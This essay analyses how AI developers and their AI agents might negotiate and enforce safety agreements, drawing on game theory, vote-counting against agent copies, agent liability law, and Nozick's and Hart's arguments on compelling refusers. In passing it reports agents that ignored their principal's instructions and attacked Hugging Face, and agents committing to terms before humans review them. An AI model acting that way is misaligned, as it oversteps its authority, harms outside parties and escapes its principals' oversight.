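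*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored newer models on 24 games, including a public goods game. For actions and outcomes in that game, GPT-5.1 scored 93 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91. Reasoning versions did about as well as the standard models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87 and its reasoning version 89, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 88 and its reasoning version 87. This is weak evidence that the gap of early 2025 has closed, because the scores combine several measures and a free rider may do well on some of them. The reasoning versions communicated worse, which could matter in a negotiation.

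None of these four studies lets one agent veto an agreement that the others want, or lets members expel an agent that breaks its terms. None tests contingent offers or participation thresholds, and none includes a model released after 2025. The agents played for tokens with no monetary value. An agent that represents a company will have instructions, perhaps to put protecting the company's lead above almost everything else, and these may affect its behavior more than the model's default tendencies do. An informative test would repeat the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues with current models, give each agent a principal with different interests, and vary what the agents are told about one another's instructions.

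### Promises written in code

AI agents could show one another exactly how they will decide, which people cannot do. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each party submits a computer program that chooses its action, and each program can read the others' code.

Suppose there are two developers. Slowing down costs a developer 5, and each one that slows gives both of them a benefit of 4.

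| | B slows | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | Both net 3 | A nets −1, B nets 4 |
| **A carries on** | A nets 4, B nets −1 | Both net 0 |

Developer A is better off by 1 if it carries on rather than slows down, whatever developer B does, and the same is true of B. Ordinary promises don't help, because each would gain by breaking its own. But suppose both submit a program that slows down if the other program is identical to it and otherwise carries on. The programs are identical, so both developers slow down and each nets 3. If either submits a different program, the other's program carries on and the developer that switched gets at most 0, so neither can gain by switching.

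The rule extends to "I join only if all join". Each of the five developers from the original example could submit a program that slows down only if all five programs contain that rule. If one developer refused, none would slow down, so nobody could free-ride.

But the threat is believable only if the principals can't replace their programs. If they can, the problem of limited commitment returns, because after a refusal the other four would do better to load new code that goes ahead without the fifth.

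An AI agent that its own principal cannot overrule is a reliable negotiating partner, but it is also the kind of system that safety agreements exist to prevent. AI safety usually requires that people can stop and correct AI systems.

It would be safer to make something simpler irrevocable, such as a deposit. In the two-developer example, a developer gains 1 by breaking the agreement, so it would comply if it stood to lose a deposit of a little more than 1. A deposit works less well for backing the threat to cancel. To stop the four developers from going ahead without the fifth, each would have to forfeit more than the 3 it would net by slowing down anyway, which would penalize it for being careful.

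### How conditional programs fail

A developer might not be able to trust the code it sees. A ten-line program is easy to check, but a frontier model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from them what it will do in a new situation. Even if someone could, that would not prove that the model shown is the one that will run. In the two-developer example, A nets 3 by slowing if B's program is genuine and −1 if it is fake, so A should take part if it thinks the chance that the program is genuine is above 25%. A developer needs more confidence in the harsher version with five developers, where one that slows nets 5 if all the others slow too and loses 5 if any of them does not. It then needs better than even odds that all four other programs are genuine, which means about 84% confidence in each.

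Showing the code may also reveal trade secrets or the worst terms a developer would accept, and a rival could then offer exactly those terms.

The rule about identical text can fail even between two honest programs. If one company's engineers add a comment to the file, the programs no longer match and both carry on. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a design that tolerates such differences. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends, after about 100 steps on average, when one cooperates without looking. Each earlier step copies that choice, so both programs cooperate even if their text differs. Long chains would be expensive, however, if each step meant running a large AI model.

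A better design can't settle a real conflict over terms. Suppose the two developers must divide ten units of permitted computing power and get nothing without a deal. If one program will accept no fewer than seven units and the other no fewer than six, they will fail to agree even if they can read each other perfectly.

This creates a race to commit first. If A visibly commits to taking at least nine units before B has decided anything, B does best to accept the remaining one. Both can see this, so each has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before studying the danger or the other party. If both commit to nine, neither gets anything. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in a 2019 post. AI agents could make it worse because they may be able to commit within seconds, before any person has looked at the terms.

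A neutral party could collect sealed programs and open them together, so that no developer gains by submitting early. That would not stop both sides from demanding too much. Suppose each developer can either demand nine units or take whatever the other leaves, and they get five each if neither demands nine. If they can't coordinate on who gives way, in equilibrium each demands nine 80% of the time. Both then demand nine, and get nothing, 64% of the time, and each can expect 1.8 units instead of 5. A fixed rule for dividing the permitted computing power, adopted before anyone submits a program, would leave less to bargain over.

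### When an agent refuses

An AI agent may refuse because its principal told it to, because it lacks the authority to accept, or because its underlying model tends to refuse in such situations. Only the first is good evidence of what the principal wants. The other parties should therefore ask the principal to confirm a refusal before they penalize the principal or pay for its consent.

Current law holds the principal responsible for what an AI agent does. The agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money, pay a fine or be a party to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software agents can form a contract between their principals even if no person reviewed what the agents did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions,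 and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed. Agents have less scope to make treaties, because a treaty binds a state only once its authorized officials consent.

If an agent refuses to sign, its principal stays outside the agreement unless the principal overrules the agent. If the agent signs and later refuses to carry out the terms, the principal is in breach. A company that uses an agent is responsible for it because the company chose the model and decided what the agent could access, and nobody else is in a better position to control it. This may seem harsh when the agent ignored the company's instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

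Penalizing an agent would achieve little. If members expelled it for breaking the rules, its principal could start a new copy under a different name within minutes. Expulsion therefore has to cover the principal and every agent that acts for it. An agent's record should also belong to its principal, or a company could escape a bad record by replacing the agent.

### Counting votes when a party can copy itself

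Copying causes even more trouble when members decide by vote. Suppose each of the five developers has one agent, and a simple majority binds everyone. If the largest developer starts five more copies of its agent, it has six of the ten votes and can bind the other four developers by itself. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need only eight agents. If an agreement takes effect once four members join, one developer could meet that threshold with four copies of its agent. Copying gives no advantage under a unanimity rule, because a single agent can already veto any decision.

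Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that such attacks are practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. An agreement among AI agents therefore needs a way to count votes in which extra copies add no voting power. The table compares three methods, assuming that the five developers own 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of their combined computing power.

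| Basis for votes | What more copies achieve | Who can win a majority vote | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | More votes | Whoever runs the most agents | Start more copies |
| One per principal | Nothing | Any three developers, even the smallest three | Split into several companies |
| Computing power | Nothing | The largest developer and any other | Buy more chips |

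Giving each principal one vote is simple, and inspectors can check who owns a company more easily than how many agents it runs. The agreement would have to treat companies under common ownership as one principal. But this rule would let three developers with 30% of the computing power overrule two with 70%. It also leaves open who counts as a principal. The United States would get several votes if each company counts, but only one if each country does.

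Allocating votes by computing power gives the most votes to the developers who could do the most damage. It also gives developers a reason to declare all their chips, because hidden ones earn no votes. But it rewards them for acquiring more computing power, which the agreement is supposed to limit. Fixing each developer's share of the votes at signing would remove that reward, but it would also preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

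The agreement could require both kinds of majority, as the ozone treaty and some bond contracts do. If a measure needed three of the five principals and two-thirds of the computing power, the largest developer could block it but would need at least two others to pass it. This rule seems the best of these options for decisions on testing or reporting, although it would not prevent a majority from abusing the minority, as a majority of Serta's lenders did.

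Counting votes by principal doesn't guarantee independent votes either. In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while groups with a mix of models did so 8.3% of the time. Five companies that license agents from one AI developer might likewise cast votes that nearly always agree, and the developer could influence all of them through how it trains the model. Members could require each principal to disclose which model its agent uses and to have a person confirm any vote that binds a party against its will.

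## When overriding a refusal is fair

Even an honest vote count doesn't make it fair to bind a party that voted no. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for requiring near-unanimity in an 1896 essay on taxation. He called it "a blatant injustice" to force people to pay for something that does not serve their interests (quoted by the economics blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

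### Whose consent counts

Wicksell wanted a parliament to fund a project only if everyone accepted both the project and their own share of the cost. According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), he reasoned that nobody could then complain, because each person would get a benefit worth at least what they paid. But he recognized that full unanimity would take too much effort, so he settled for a majority of three-quarters or seven-eighths, as the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut* explains. With five developers, a three-quarters rule would let four override the fifth, while a seven-eighths rule would still require all five. The nuclear test ban has 35 of the 44 ratifications it needs, which would satisfy a three-quarters rule but not a seven-eighths rule.

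A developer that blocks a safety limit can go on endangering other people, who never consented to the danger. By contrast, when a vote on an ordinary public project such as a village bridge fails, nobody loses anything they had. In the harsher version of the five-developer example, one veto leaves the other four worse off by 20 in total. That loss comes on top of the bargaining effort that Buchanan and Tullock count against unanimity.

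A defender of the veto who says the four should pay the fifth to stop is assuming that the fifth has a right to endanger them. If the four have a right to safety instead, the fifth needs their consent to carry on. An argument from consent can't settle which side holds what Calabresi and Melamed call the entitlement. The argument works best when a refusal leaves the others no worse off than before. In that case, if they want the refuser's help, they should offer terms it will accept.

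### What free riders owe

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under shared rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Pomona College's course notes *Hart on Natural Rights* explain that this duty doesn't depend on a promise. Some people have given up freedom to produce a good that everyone can enjoy, and making the others do the same restores equal freedom. John Rawls later called this idea the principle of fairness.

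If four of the five developers slow down and the fifth does not, the fifth nets 8 and the others net 3 each. On Hart's view, the fifth owes the others the same restraint, which would bring everyone to 5. His principle applies only to arrangements that benefit everyone, so it gives no reason to compel an objector.

Nozick rejects the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that 364 of your neighbors find a public address system and decide that everyone, including you, should take a turn entertaining the neighborhood for a day. Your turn comes after 138 days. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, but a whole year of the entertainment may be worth less to you than the day you would give up. Nozick thinks you owe nothing. He also thinks people may not throw books into your house and then demand payment, even if you have no better use for the money.

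One reply is that people owe something only for benefits they have willingly accepted, a condition Rawls included in his version of the principle of fair play. A resident can refuse a neighborhood broadcast by keeping the window shut, but nobody can decline safety from a catastrophe, so a developer that refuses to slow down would owe nothing under this condition.

In *The Principle of Fairness and Free-Rider Problems* (1982), Richard Arneson argues that receiving a good that nobody can decline can be enough to oblige someone to contribute to it. The good must be worth what each recipient must contribute, and the group must divide the burden fairly. It must also be impractical to win people over by offering them separate private benefits. For an AI agreement, the last condition means members should try offers such as access to chips or joint research before they compel anyone.

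George Klosko's *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987) adds that some goods, such as national defense, are indispensable to almost any life. We can therefore presume that people want them, which we can't do for neighborhood broadcasts. Safety from a global catastrophe is clearly such a good. But a developer who wants that safety could still doubt that a particular limit on training provides any, and Klosko's presumption doesn't settle that dispute.

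Nozick has further objections that these answers only partly meet. He asks why the person who benefits least should do as much as everyone else. A fair agreement could require less of a developer that gains little, or cover part of its costs. He also points out that someone might withhold help to promote a different plan. A developer might want strict testing instead of a limit on the pace of progress, and joining the others would make their plan harder to change. Giving new members a vote on the rules would help, though they could still be outvoted.

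Nozick's most basic objection is that even if you owe something, it does not follow that others may force you to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he still held a version of this view in his last book, writing in 2001 that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference.

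But a developer that races ahead may be doing harm, not just failing to contribute. Someone who won't take a turn sweeping the street leaves it as dirty as it was, while someone who dumps waste there makes it worse. If a developer's restraint is valuable because its project endangers other people, the developer is like the person dumping waste, and Nozick's defense of unwilling neighbors does not apply.

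### Nozick's independents

Nozick discusses dangerous refusers separately. He imagines a territory with no government, where people hire protective associations to defend their rights and punish offenders. One association becomes dominant, but a few people, whom he calls independents, never join and continue to punish offenders by their own methods. An independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves may well punish an innocent member of the association.

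The association could let someone who refuses to join act on his own, and make him compensate anyone he harms by mistake. Nozick argues that this is not enough, partly because of fear. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. So would everyone else he might attack, and most of them would get no money because he would never attack them. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and the person who causes them may be unable to pay. These reasons are stronger for a project that might kill millions of people, since nobody can compensate the dead.

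He also proposes that if you know an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, you may not do it until you have checked that condition from the best position you can feasibly reach. The independent may not punish someone based on a reading of tea leaves, even if that person happens to be guilty. Similarly, a developer could not defend a reckless training run by pointing out afterwards that nothing went wrong.

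The association may therefore forbid the independent's method, but it must compensate him if the ban puts him at a disadvantage. Nozick compares him to a person with epilepsy who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Forbidding him to drive makes other people safer at his expense, so they should make up for the disadvantage. If he needed $8,000 a year for taxis and a car would have cost him $5,000, they would owe him $3,000. Because the ban has taken away independents' means of protecting themselves, the association can usually compensate them more cheaply by protecting them against its own members.

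This duty to compensate covers only disadvantages relative to people's normal situation, not the loss of one's most profitable option. A manufacturer forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process is owed nothing if it can earn a living in another way, and neither is someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with other people's lives.

Nozick argues that an association may have the right to forbid something only if it compensates the party it restricts. This is his reply to the objection that the association either has the right to forbid it and owes nothing, or lacks the right and should stop. Requiring compensation also discourages bans that harm the other party more than they benefit members. If members value their extra safety at 8 and a ban would disadvantage the other party by 10, they won't want to pay 10 to impose it.

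### A developer that never signed

Suppose a developer outside an agreement plans a training run that the members fear could produce an AI nobody can control. Under Nozick's argument, the members may stop the run if the danger is serious enough, because the run could cause a disaster even if the developer makes no further wrong decision.

Nozick's argument does not let members stop a developer from becoming powerful merely because it might misuse its power later, even if waiting would leave them less able to defend themselves. So members may not seize a developer's chips just because it could someday use them for a dangerous run, though they may act against preparations for a run it has already planned. The MIRI draft goes further by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The restriction is harder to accept for AI than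 for Nozick's associations, because a developer with enough chips might finish a run before anyone could stop it, and a catastrophe might be impossible to reverse.

Refusing to sell the developer chips needs much less justification than using force. Nozick remarks that a restaurant is not entitled to your business, however good its food, and a developer is likewise not entitled to a supplier's chips. The members can therefore refuse to sell before they have grounds for force, unless they have already promised to supply the developer.

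How much members owe the developer depends on the business it has left. Suppose it earns $3 billion a year from its existing models and expected another $2 billion from the new one. If it keeps the existing business, members owe it nothing for the lost $2 billion under Nozick's principle. If the ban closes its only business, members should pay enough for it to move into permitted work.

If the outsider is a state, it may also lose some of its ability to defend itself against members that have powerful AI. Members could protect it against their own systems by giving it defensive tools and letting its inspectors into their laboratories. This protection would be the closest equivalent to what Nozick's association offers independents.

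The hardest question in the argument is who judges the risk. In Nozick's story, everyone has the same right to stop unreliable methods, but only the dominant association is strong enough to act on its judgment without being stopped. Nozick says it may demand evidence that a method is reliable and forbid the method if the evidence is insufficient, but it may not require others to get its approval first. It must also tolerate methods roughly as safe as its own. If members accept a 1% chance of disaster from their own projects, they can't reasonably stop an outsider whose project has a 1.2% chance, but they could stop one with a 20% chance.

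The association still decides whether it has respected these limits. Nozick doesn't claim that its strength makes it right, but a weaker party has nobody else to appeal to. The United States and China have no dominant association above them, so his account is little help in deciding whose judgment should prevail.

The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard published a different objection in 1977. He argued that a committed anarchist might be so distressed by the rise of a state that no payment could compensate him, and that one such person would be enough to defeat Nozick's argument. A government that considers AI essential to national survival could likewise say that no payment would be enough.

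The best reply is that Nozick's principle covers only disadvantages compared with a normal situation, not everything a person feels about a ban. If refusers set their own compensation, any of them could get a veto by naming an infinite price. This reply is weaker when the loss is real but money can't replace it. A state that loses military security has a much better claim than a company that dislikes regulation, and if members cannot protect that state, they have not met Nozick's condition for stopping it.

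The table shows which treatment each argument supports.

| Argument | Free rider that endangers nobody | Objector that endangers nobody | Refuser whose project endangers others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicksell on consent | Buyout, or a vote of at least three-quarters | Buyout, or a vote of at least three-quarters | Undecided until we know who holds the right |
| Fairness, with Arneson's conditions | Compulsion, if private benefits can't win it over | Freedom to refuse | Compulsion, if the refuser also gains from the agreement |
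| Nozick on risk | Exclusion at most | Exclusion at most | Compulsion, with compensation for a serious disadvantage |

### A refuser that sincerely doubts the danger

The principle of fairness could excuse a developer that honestly believes its project is safe, because by its own estimate the agreement's burdens outweigh its benefits. Sincerity matters much less under Nozick's argument, which lets the association stop the man with the tea leaves even if he is completely sincere.

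But members can also be sincerely wrong. Nozick considers two groups that each trust their own methods and think the other group's methods are very dangerous. He doubts that any procedure would settle their disagreement, because each may prefer fighting to accepting a ruling against it. Telling them that whoever is right should win won't bring peace either, since each group will think it is right.

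A buyout can sometimes avoid the argument, because nobody has to change their mind about the danger. In the harsher five-developer example, the developer that puts the danger at a tenth of the others' estimate expects a net loss of 4 from slowing down. The other four could pay it a little over 4 and still keep almost 16 of their combined gain of 20.

If the developer refuses every reasonable payment, the members' case for compelling it depends on evidence that outsiders can check. Members and the developer could agree beforehand on tests that would count for or against the project. If the evidence is evenly balanced, exclusion is easier to justify than force, because members can refuse to supply a project they distrust without claiming to know that it is dangerous. However, if even a small chance of catastrophe is too much to impose on other people, members need to show only that the risk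 is well above what they accept from one another, not that catastrophe is likely.

### A poor state that would give up growth

Wicksell thought that voting on taxes by consent would give just results only if wealth was justly distributed to begin with. If a poor state accepts an AI agreement because it urgently needs the money on offer, its consent is weaker than a rich state's would be.

*Collective Coercion* (Means and Kuo, 2016) describes a related kind of pressure, in which someone makes an offer to many people at once when each person's best choice depends on what the others do and they can't coordinate a response. For example, suppose members of an AI agreement trade chips only with one another. Each poor state that signs leaves the rest with fewer trading partners, so all of them might sign an agreement they would have rejected as a group. Negotiating together would protect them better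 than each having its own right to refuse.

Means and Kuo suggest asking whether everyone affected shares one uncontested value, whether the choice touches on individual dignity, and whether a market could put a price on what is at stake. A central decision about audit rules for AI companies is easier to defend by these criteria than one about how a poor country may develop.

Members should first ask whether the state's AI endangers anyone. Using existing models in schools and hospitals is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, so Nozick's argument doesn't justify forbidding it. If the agreement restricts something the state needs, members should compensate it. For example, if the state could run its own data center for $200 million a year but must now rent equivalent computing power abroad for $500 million, members would owe it $300 million a year.

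They may owe more if the state cannot spare the other $200 million. Nozick notes that some people would have protected themselves with their own time and effort, which they can't use to buy a replacement service. The association must then cover whatever they can't afford without hardship. Similarly, a state that would have built its data center largely with its own labor and land might need nearly the full $500 million. It is therefore right to buy out most poor states, and compelling them would be fair only if the danger were serious and they received this compensation. The ozone treaty's fund and later deadlines came much closer to this than a trade ban alone would have.

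### A refuser that wants to be paid

Paying refusers encourages others to refuse. Nozick distinguishes between two neighbors who plan an ugly building. One wants the building, so paying him not to build it is an ordinary bargain. The other drew up the plan only to sell his promise not to carry it out. The people who pay him would be no worse off if he had left them alone, or if such payments were impossible.

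Nozick treats blackmail similarly. A writer who finds damaging information about someone may ask to be paid for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as the omission would cost in royalties. On this view, a developer that expected $200 million in profit from a lawful project could ask for no more than $200 million to cancel it, even if the others would pay $2 billion. A developer that announced the project only to get a payment could not ask for anything. If the project is dangerous enough for members to prohibit, even the first developer can claim compensation only for the disadvantage the ban causes.

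Members can infer a developer's motives from what it did before anyone offered money. Orders for chips, hired researchers and contracts with customers are better evidence of a real project than an announcement. Members could limit payments to projects that were under way before a past date, although this would reward companies that started racing early. An independent body should set the amount, because open bargaining would let the developer demand more money for a bigger threat. The risk of extortion is therefore a reason to compel the developer and cap its compensation if the project is dangerous, and to let it refuse but pay it nothing if the project isn't.

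### Members that exaggerate the risk

Members who want to stop a competitor may also claim that its project is dangerous. Nozick forbids this, since he doesn't allow the dominant association to suppress others merely to remain dominant. But his compensation rule is a poor safeguard, because a wealthy competitor that loses its most promising project but keeps the rest of its business gets nothing.

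Even full compensation might not make it fair to override a refusal. Suppose a ban costs a competitor 5 and gives the members safety worth only 1, but also brings them 6 in extra profits from customers who have nowhere else to go. The members can pay the competitor 5 and still come out 2 ahead. The competitor has no reason to complain, but the customers bear the cost. Without the extra profits, the members would not pay 5 for safety worth 1.

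Members should therefore have to apply the same limit to their own projects, and someone with no financial stake should judge the evidence. The judge could review each case without knowing which company submitted it, at least when the technical details don't reveal that. If a member could run the same project under the same safeguards, the members have no safety reason to stop or exclude the outsider, and cutting off its chips would only protect their own sales.
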